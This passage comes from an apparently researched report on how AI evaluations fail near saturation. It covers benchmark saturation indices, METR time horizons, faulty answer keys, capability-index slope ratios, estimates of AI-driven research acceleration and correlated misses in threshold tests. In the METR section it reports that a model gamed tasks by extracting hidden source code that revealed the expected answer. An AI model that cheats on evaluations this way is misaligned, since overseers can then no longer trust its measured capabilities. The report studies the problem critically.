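Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE and S = exp(−R²)

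SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the gap is small compared with SE, R is close to 0 and the saturation index S is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high".

The count of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, so they use the square root of the number of questions to stop size from dominating the results. If a test has 400 questions and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, they treat it as if it had 20 questions, which gives an index of 0.86, or high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.05, or low saturation. When they used the full number of questions on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a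 correlation of 0.92). The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain, and the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

The index also doesn't show whether the top models are bunched near the maximum score or far below it. Five models that all score about 20% would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. A stagnant test may become useful again when a new kind of model starts solving its questions.

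A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation index by definition. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than free-form ones.

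Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that expert-written benchmarks last longer and that keeping the test data private does not help. The evidence for both conclusions is thin. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average than expert-written ones, so age could explain some of the advantage. They name ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one of the durable expert-written benchmarks. Opus 4.6 later scored 94% on its first version, so expert writing may delay saturation but does not prevent it.

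Keeping test questions private prevents models from recalling published answers, but it doesn't stop the test from becoming too easy as models improve.

Readers often can't tell when a lead on a benchmark is noise. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### METR's shortage of long tasks

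METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation shows up as a very uncertain estimate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's horizon. To estimate that length precisely, METR needs some long tasks that the model usually fails. Without them, the range of plausible horizons becomes very wide.

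In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This narrowed the uncertainty for existing models, but Opus 4.6 came out the following month and solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

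Statistical method also matters more near the limit. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and changed less for earlier ones. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused an even bigger problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

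| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, leaving little to limit the estimate. A suite with hundreds of long tasks would probably have given closer answers, because the model would have solved or failed many of them without cheating.

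METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research. That is reasonable, but the trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it, and the other benchmarks may be near their own limits.

### Errors in the tests themselves

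Most benchmarks contain some questions with wrong answer keys or faulty scoring. These questions matter little while models fail many others, but they can account for most of the remaining failures when scores approach the maximum.

Lee gives the example of MMLU, a broad knowledge test in which about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Suppose a model never gets credit on those questions. If it answers 60% of the sound questions correctly, it scores 56%, and the faulty questions account for about 15% of its lost marks. If it answers 99% correctly, it scores 93%, and they account for 87%. The practical maximum is therefore about 93%, and Lee reports that frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A score well above 93% would be a reason to suspect that the model had memorised the answer key.

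Checking questions in advance doesn't remove every error. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, contains 500 problems that human engineers checked and judged solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could never pass them honestly, the practical maximum would be about 84%. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists scores of 80.8% for that model, 80.9% for Opus 4.5 and 80.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so these models may have been much closer to the limit than their scores suggest. The 84% figure is rough because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions and reject others. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings as an example of a plateau caused by the test. OpenAI also found that scores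 increasingly depended on whether models had seen the relevant code in training, so a higher score could reflect familiarity with the benchmark.

Tests of difficult mathematics also contain errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors are easy to miss while models fail most of a test, because evaluators expect wrong answers. Once models become strong, an evaluator should check a sample of their failures before concluding that the models have reached a limit.

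### Harder tasks and tasks without a maximum

The obvious remedy is harder questions. On a test with a slope of 0.15, the questions would have to become about 26 points harder to bring a model from 99% back to 68%. A designer can also make them too hard at first. According to Lee, the best model scored 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam when the test came out in early 2025, and the top score had reached 44.7% by April 2026. By the formula, each question gave about twice as much information about the leading model at the later date.

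Long tasks are expensive because people must be timed doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers to do this, since many would have to give up their jobs.

METR released an updated task suite in November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take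 a person about a working week. If METR has to estimate the length of the longest tasks instead of timing people, the suite can include longer tasks, but errors in those estimates will directly affect models' measured time horizons.

Another remedy is to use tasks with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version. A model's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than the person only below that budget.

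The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. A better model can score higher on such a task until the program can't be made any faster. But the differences between these models were small, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. A single contest is also weak evidence of how well models do other kinds of research.

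Many open-ended tasks need people to grade them. One task in METR's updated suite was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A task that every model fails shows that they all lack the skill, but like a task they all pass, it can't be used to rank them. The models' failure on this task also means that evaluators can't yet solve the shortage of experts by having AI models design the replacement tests.

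### Reading how models solved the old tasks

One model may solve a problem directly, while another makes several mistakes and recovers before reaching the same right answer. Both get the same score, but the difference is visible in their transcripts, the full records of their reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict how a model will do on harder ones.

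The researchers recreated saturation using older data from science, maths, coding and cybersecurity:

1. They grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. Seven or eight models from one period served as references for predicting the abilities of eight from the next.
2. They called a question saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly.
3. They used only correct solutions to saturated questions to predict each new model's ability, so the number of right answers gave nothing away.
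4. They compared the predictions with abilities estimated from the remaining, harder questions, using an item response model.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two models' solutions to the same problem and picks the one that shows more capability. The researchers first use the judge to compare reference models of known ability, which shows how its preferences correspond to differences in ability. They can then place each new model on the same scale.

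Across 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, which is 5.3 times lower than the 1.37 for a baseline that used scores alone. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell by less, from about 1.17 units to 0.51. The eight coding models from early 2026 spanned about one unit of estimated ability, so the method could often detect a large improvement but would struggle to rank models of similar ability.

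The baseline was also easy to beat because it in effect predicted no progress. Scores can't separate the models on saturated questions, so the baseline gave every new model the average ability of the previous period's models. A forecast that extended the recent trend would probably have done better. Even so, the other ways of using transcripts, such as having a judge grade each one separately or measuring features like length, did not significantly beat this baseline with all four domains combined.

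Pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. When the researchers repeated the test for earlier periods in maths and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of ten cases.

Many developers hide their models' reasoning, which also limits the method. Removing the reasoning from transcripts made the squared error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. But even without the reasoning, the method beat the baseline on coding transcripts from all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

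The most serious failure was in maths in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the data. The reference models from late 2024 did not reason at length before answering. The mean squared error was 0.24 for three new models that also did not, but 6.20 for five reasoning models, all of which the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the reasoning text from their transcripts reduced the error only to 3.37, so unfamiliar text explained only part of it.

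An evaluator who relied on transcripts would have been falsely reassured just as a new training approach made models much more capable. Transcripts are therefore better as a reason to investigate a model further than as evidence that it is below a capability threshold.

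## Measuring the pace of progress, overall and by domain

Evaluators add harder benchmarks to a capability index as old ones saturate, so the index can keep rising after scores on most of its tests are near their maximum. Evaluators can plot the index against model release dates and use the trend to decide when to repeat expensive tests and to spot a model that has improved much more than expected.

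Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At roughly 5 points for each doubling of METR's time horizon, the horizon should double every

12 × 5/14 ≈ 4.3 months

METR's own figures from January 2026 gave a doubling time of about three months since 2024. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that the conversion from points to horizons is rough and that METR's correction in March lowered the newest horizons.

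### When to test again

A developer could repeat its tests on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, or whenever the index rises by a fixed amount. At 14 points a year, testing after every 5-point rise would mean a full round of tests about every four months. The two rules give different answers when progress is uneven. Suppose a new model scores 8 points higher than one the developer tested two months ago. Under the points rule, the developer would test again at once, but under the six-month schedule it could wait another four months.

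Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves more to judgement. Under the policy, Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports on its models. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes the analysis. An index could make that phrase more precise.

An index value may come too late to be useful, because someone first has to train the model and run the benchmarks. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, the model looked likely to have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, before letting staff use it widely.

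### Anthropic's slope ratio

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a way to check whether its progress was speeding up. It uses its own version of Epoch's index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few of them connect Anthropic's results with those of other developers, so AECI values aren't comparable with Epoch's. The method has four steps:

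1. Take the highest AECI value for each Claude model across its settings.
2. Drop every model that didn't beat all the earlier ones.
3. Pick one of the remaining models as a breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the values before it and another to the values after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier slope.

A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic repeated the calculation with a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

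An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Four models score 120, 127, 134 and 141 at six-month intervals, which is a steady 14 points a year. A fifth model scores 149 only two months after the fourth. If the later line starts where the earlier one stops, the results are:

| Breakpoint | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| Third model | 19.4 | 1.4 |
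| Fourth model | 48 | 3.4 |

An early breakpoint mixes the jump with ordinary progress, while a late one makes the ratio depend on a single new model's score and release date. If the fifth model had come out a month later with the same score, the last ratio would be 2.3. Real models don't have one obvious date. For example, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

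Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview's index value precisely. To get error bars, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, using a random 80% of the benchmarks each time. It also removed groups of models and families of benchmarks, and found the ratio relatively stable. Finally, it refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release.

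These checks are useful, but they all use the same pool of benchmarks and the same few Claude models, so they can't reveal what a benchmark outside that pool would have shown.

### Whether one model breaks the trend

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In the Opus 4.7 system card, it fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8. Dividing these gaps by the slope puts Opus 4.7 about one month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

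Whether 5.8 points is surprising depends on how closely the earlier models follow the line. Suppose that eight evenly spaced models scatter around it with a standard deviation s of 1.5 points. The standard error for predicting the ninth is

s√(1 + 1/8 + 4.5²/42) ≈ 1.9 points

The 1/8 reflects uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term reflects uncertainty about its slope. With so few models, the 95% range extends about 2.45 standard errors, or 4.7 points, in each direction, so a gap of 5.8 points would stand out but a gap of 1.0 would not. If the new model's value has a further error of 3 points because few benchmarks are hard enough for it, the range grows to more than 7 points in each direction, which would include the 5.8-point gap. That is why Anthropic wrote only that Mythos Preview "appears to be above" the earlier trend.

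Even when the gap is clear, the developer may have made a one-time jump and returned to its old pace, or the pace itself may have increased. Suppose a model arrives two months after the last one on the old trend and scores 6 points above the trend line. That score fits both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires later models. Six months after that last on-trend model, new models should still be about 6 points above the line if there was a one-time jump, but about 18 points above it if the pace increased.

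Opus 4.7 was not above the trend line as Mythos Preview was. This was some evidence for a one-time jump, since a general speed-up should have lifted both models. But Anthropic must have developed them largely in parallel, so Opus 4.7 had little chance to benefit from whatever made Mythos Preview better. Opus 4.7 also didn't affect the slope ratio, because the method drops models that don't set a record.

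By November 2026, Anthropic had changed its view. In the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, it wrote that a change of slope now describes the trend better than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz also puts Mythos 5.2 almost 5 AECI points above Mythos 5.1, released less than three months earlier. On the old trend, the gain over that time would have been at most about 3.5 points.

### Other ways to measure the pace

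OpenAI also has its own index, which appears as OECI in thezvi's review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch's 14 points a year, but the difference isn't a ratio of slopes, because the periods overlap and OpenAI may have used different benchmarks and models.

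OpenAI has also proposed that developers compare perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity doesn't saturate the way an exam does, and nobody has to write questions for it.

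OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before any training in reasoning or tool use. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this misses at least half of what goes into a model. In OpenAI's own results, for example, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though Epoch's index rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Perplexity then improved a great deal from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Developers also split text into tokens in different ways. A model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its perplexity can be higher even if it predicts the same text equally well.

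Success on real work is a further measure. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks that its staff give them:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these tasks, the 50% time horizon in October was probably no more than about three hours, well below METR's estimates for recent models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. He adds that the gap is widening, because the 80% time horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

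He has a good case about the level, but the figures in the table don't show slow growth. Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.5 to 0.7. Between March and October, the log-odds for tasks of a given length rose by about 1.0 to 1.3. The horizon therefore went through 1.5 to 2.8 doublings in seven months, or one every 2.5 to 4.6 months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The horizon at 80% success may still be growing more slowly, since that requires agents to become reliable and not just to succeed more often. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they moved on to harder tasks, the success rates understate progress.

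### When one domain moves faster than the rest

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a data note for Epoch AI, compares the two leading models of September 2026:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

At a pace of 14 points a year, GPT-6 Astra's overall lead amounted to less than two months of progress, while its lag in software engineering amounted to more than two months. It scored a record 170 in mathematics. These gaps are small enough that someone following only the overall trend would miss little.

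Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cybersecurity index and compared new models with a straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend when it came out, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The model's seven-month lead in cybersecurity is larger than its five-month lead over Anthropic's general trend, but the interval around the cybersecurity estimate is wide enough to include both figures. There is good evidence of a jump in cybersecurity, but only weak evidence that it was larger than the jump elsewhere.

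Some early comparisons did not show Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. Evaluators had run some of the tests on an early version of Mythos Preview that was only about as good as GPT-5.5, and several of the benchmarks were close to saturated. The lead became clear once evaluators tested the finished version and researchers released harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

It's also unclear whether the jump covered all of cybersecurity. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Finding the flaw is a separate skill, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for it, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations reported in their software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview.

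More spending could explain much of this increase, since Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that both Mythos Preview and earlier models were very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

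An overall trend can hide a jump like this almost completely. Suppose ten domains have equal weight in an index and each rises 14 points a year. In one release, hacking jumps 20 points above its trend while the other nine stay on theirs. The overall index is then only 20/10 = 2 points above its trend. With the scatter in the earlier example, a gap has to exceed 4.7 points to stand out, so hacking would need to jump more than 47 points above its trend to be noticeable in the overall index.

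A separate trend for hacking would reveal the jump much sooner. It would be noisier, because fewer benchmarks go into it, but even with twice the scatter the limit would be about 9 points. The cost is more false alarms. If each of ten independent domain trends has a 2.5% chance of looking too high by luck, at least one will do so in

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

of releases. That is acceptable if an alarm only leads to more testing in that domain. It would be a poor reason to delay a release.

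### Whether AI is causing the acceleration

A slope ratio can show that a developer is improving its models faster than before, but not why. The reason matters because AI systems now help build their successors. Anthropic has a capability threshold for models that speed up its AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A developer can also double its pace by buying more computing power or having better ideas, and neither would bring it closer to that threshold.

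In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. The people behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. Staff had also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had produced major research results on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan.

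Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them. The geometric mean was about four times, compared with having no AI help. The survey was an informal poll on Slack with 130 responses, so the figure is a rough impression. Research also requires computing power to test ideas at scale, so faster staff don't produce equally fast progress. If u is the gain in staff productivity and ε is the elasticity (how strongly progress responds to it), the overall gain is

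G = u^ε

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. With u = 40 and G = 2, the elasticity ε is about 0.19, so a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that the same gain would make it about 1.75 times as fast. That implies an elasticity of about 0.4, at which a productivity gain of less than six times would double the pace. The estimated speedup depends more on the elasticity than on the survey, and nobody has measured the elasticity well.

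OpenAI's data give another rough estimate. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep coding agents for three months. Suppose that progress depends on staff and computing power, and that doubling both would double the pace. Then the two answers are consistent if the elasticity for staff is about 0.41 and the agents speed up progress by

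(1/0.6)^0.41 ≈ 1.2

This relies on people's guesses about a hypothetical trade, but it shows how staff can value agents very highly even if the agents add only modestly to the overall pace. Measures of activity can be even more misleading. The iXBT article reports that agent activity at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had warned in September, in the first *Research acceleration* report (2026), that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as these measures.

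Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 METR, an outside organization, estimated the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. The estimate concerns an unreleased internal Anthropic model, not Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's estimate for Mythos 5.2 is easy to confuse with METR's. The point estimate was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits gave 2 or more. It appears to be a slope ratio, since Anthropic had used 100 refits for its index in April. If so, it compares the present pace of progress with the earlier pace, whereas METR compares the present pace with what it would be without AI.

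We can turn one into the other only by making assumptions. Suppose that AI was already speeding up research by 1.2 times in the earlier period, and that computing power and human ideas have since raised the pace by 1.4 times. AI's total contribution is then

1.2 × 1.88/1.4 ≈ 1.6

If AI caused the whole increase, its contribution is 1.2 × 1.88, or about 2.3. The same slope ratio is therefore consistent with a contribution well below 2 or above 2, which is one reason Mowshowitz and Anthropic disagree about the threshold.

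This also takes time to appear in an index. Anthropic noted in April that the slope up to Mythos Preview could reflect help only from earlier models. If METR is right about the unreleased model, that model's effect on the trend will become visible only when Anthropic tests the successors it is helping to build.

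## How threshold tests in several domains can fail together

If one release crosses several thresholds or one fault lowers every score, tests in five domains give a developer fewer than five independent chances to notice that a model has become dangerous. Some harms also require a mixture of skills that no single test covers.

### Several thresholds crossed at once

Suppose five thresholds sit at 160, 162, 163, 165 and 168 on one capability scale. If a developer's models gain 15 points a year, they go from the lowest threshold to the highest in about six and a half months. But progress comes in releases, so if the current model is at 159 and the next is at 165, the new model reaches or passes four of the five thresholds at once, although six points is less than five months of progress.

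Suppose the developer starts work on a safeguard when its models come within five points of a threshold, and that its one safeguards team needs three months for each. Counting from the first warning:

| Threshold | Models cross it | Safeguard is ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Month 4.0 | Month 3 | None |
| 162 | Month 5.6 | Month 6 | 0.4 months |
| 163 | Month 6.4 | Month 9 | 2.6 months |
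| 165 | Month 8.0 | Month 12 | 4.0 months |
| 168 | Month 10.4 | Month 15 | 4.6 months |

Every warning came four months ahead, which would have been enough time for any one of these safeguards alone. If the thresholds had been ten points apart, the same team would have met every deadline.

Real thresholds don't share a common scale. Anthropic's biology thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, while its threshold for AI research describes the pace of the company's own progress. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that there is no agreed single measure of the AI capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. Placing a threshold on an index would require knowing which index value corresponds to the ability to cause a particular harm.

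Models are also better at some domains than others, which usually spreads the crossings out. If g is a model's general level and u is how far it is above or below that level in one domain, it crosses a threshold T when

g + u ≥ T, or g ≥ T − u

Here are the same five thresholds with invented values of u:

| Domain | Threshold | u | General level at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 160 | +7 | 153 |
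| Manipulation | 162 | −3 | 165 |
| AI research | 163 | 0 | 163 |
| Biology | 165 | −5 | 170 |
| Self-proliferation | 168 | −4 | 172 |

The crossings now span 19 points, or about 15 months. Other values of u could have brought them closer together, but if u is unrelated to the thresholds, the spread grows on average. The thresholds here have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If u has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of the crossings is √(2.7² + 5²), or about 5.7 points. The drawback of the extra time is that the cybersecurity crossing comes more than five months before the general score reaches 160.

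Some evidence suggests that progress is uneven in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. These are individual tasks, though, and the gains and losses may largely cancel out within a domain.

One release can also take a test from never solved to always solved. AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Someone tracking only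 the success rate on this test would have seen no intermediate score.

### One fault in every test

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has crossed all five thresholds and each test has a 10% chance of missing the crossing. If the errors are independent, all five tests miss in 0.1⁵ of cases, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a shared fault occurs 8% of the time and makes every test miss. To keep each test's overall miss rate at 10%, the chance q of a miss when there is no shared fault has to satisfy

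0.08 + 0.92q = 0.10

which gives q ≈ 0.022. The results are:

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| A particular test misses | 10% | 10% |
| At least one test misses | 41% | 18% |
| Some tests miss and others don't | 41% | 10% |
| All five tests miss | 0.001% | 8% |

An evaluator who checked the tests one at a time would find the same 10% miss rate in both columns, even though the suite with the shared fault is 8,000 times as likely to miss everything. That suite would even look more trustworthy, because its test results disagree less often.

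The shared fault also removes most of the benefit of running five tests instead of one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed all five thresholds and an 80% chance that it has crossed none, and that the tests never raise false alarms. One clean result lowers the 20% to 2.4%. Five clean results lower it to about one in 400,000 if the tests' errors are independent, but only to 2.0% if the tests share the fault.

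A shared fault can matter even if it doesn't always make the tests miss. If each test misses 60% of the time when the fault is present, and its overall miss rate is still 10%, all five tests miss together in about 0.6% of cases. That is well below the 8% for a fault that always causes a miss, but still about 600 times the rate for independent errors.

### How much the setup changes the score

Weak elicitation is a plausible shared fault, because one team often builds the scaffold for all of a model's tests. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. Some of that gain was specific to the benchmark, because the best scaffolds tend to include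 advice on fixing the kind of bug it contains. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation made more difference than the model version on certain tasks.

Too little computing time can have a similar effect. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and all of them used the same scaffold:

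| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

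The gains on the top two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little largely because evaluators already give them generous limits. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software tasks improved by about 25%. HealthBench's usual limit is tiny, but a much larger one still barely helped. A tight limit is therefore a partial fault, like the one that makes each test miss 60% of the time, because it would lower the mathematics score but barely change the medical one.

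Allowing only one answer lowered results on all five benchmarks. Counting the best of a model's repeated answers instead of its first raised results by 6 to 17 points. Part of this gain is automatic, because extra attempts can't lower a model's best score. Whether an evaluator should count the gain depends on the harm. A hacker can see whether an attack worked and try again, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not find out which of several answers was right.

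Computing time seems to matter most in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold.

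For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. At the smaller limit, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains, so the choice of limit was worth about

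2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

of progress. AISI also found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger limit, and at that pace the gap is about eight months. Both figures are rough, because the longest task in the suite takes people 12 hours and a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. But either is long compared with the gap between releases.

The gap is larger for newer models, which get more out of extra tokens, so an evaluator who uses the same limit every year will miss more ability with each generation. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and because success rates without a limit are too high to calculate a horizon. That makes sense for measuring a trend, but comparing a model with a threshold requires the larger limit.

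Testing a single domain is fairly inexpensive. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, so a suite of 70 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $3,500, which many attackers could also afford.

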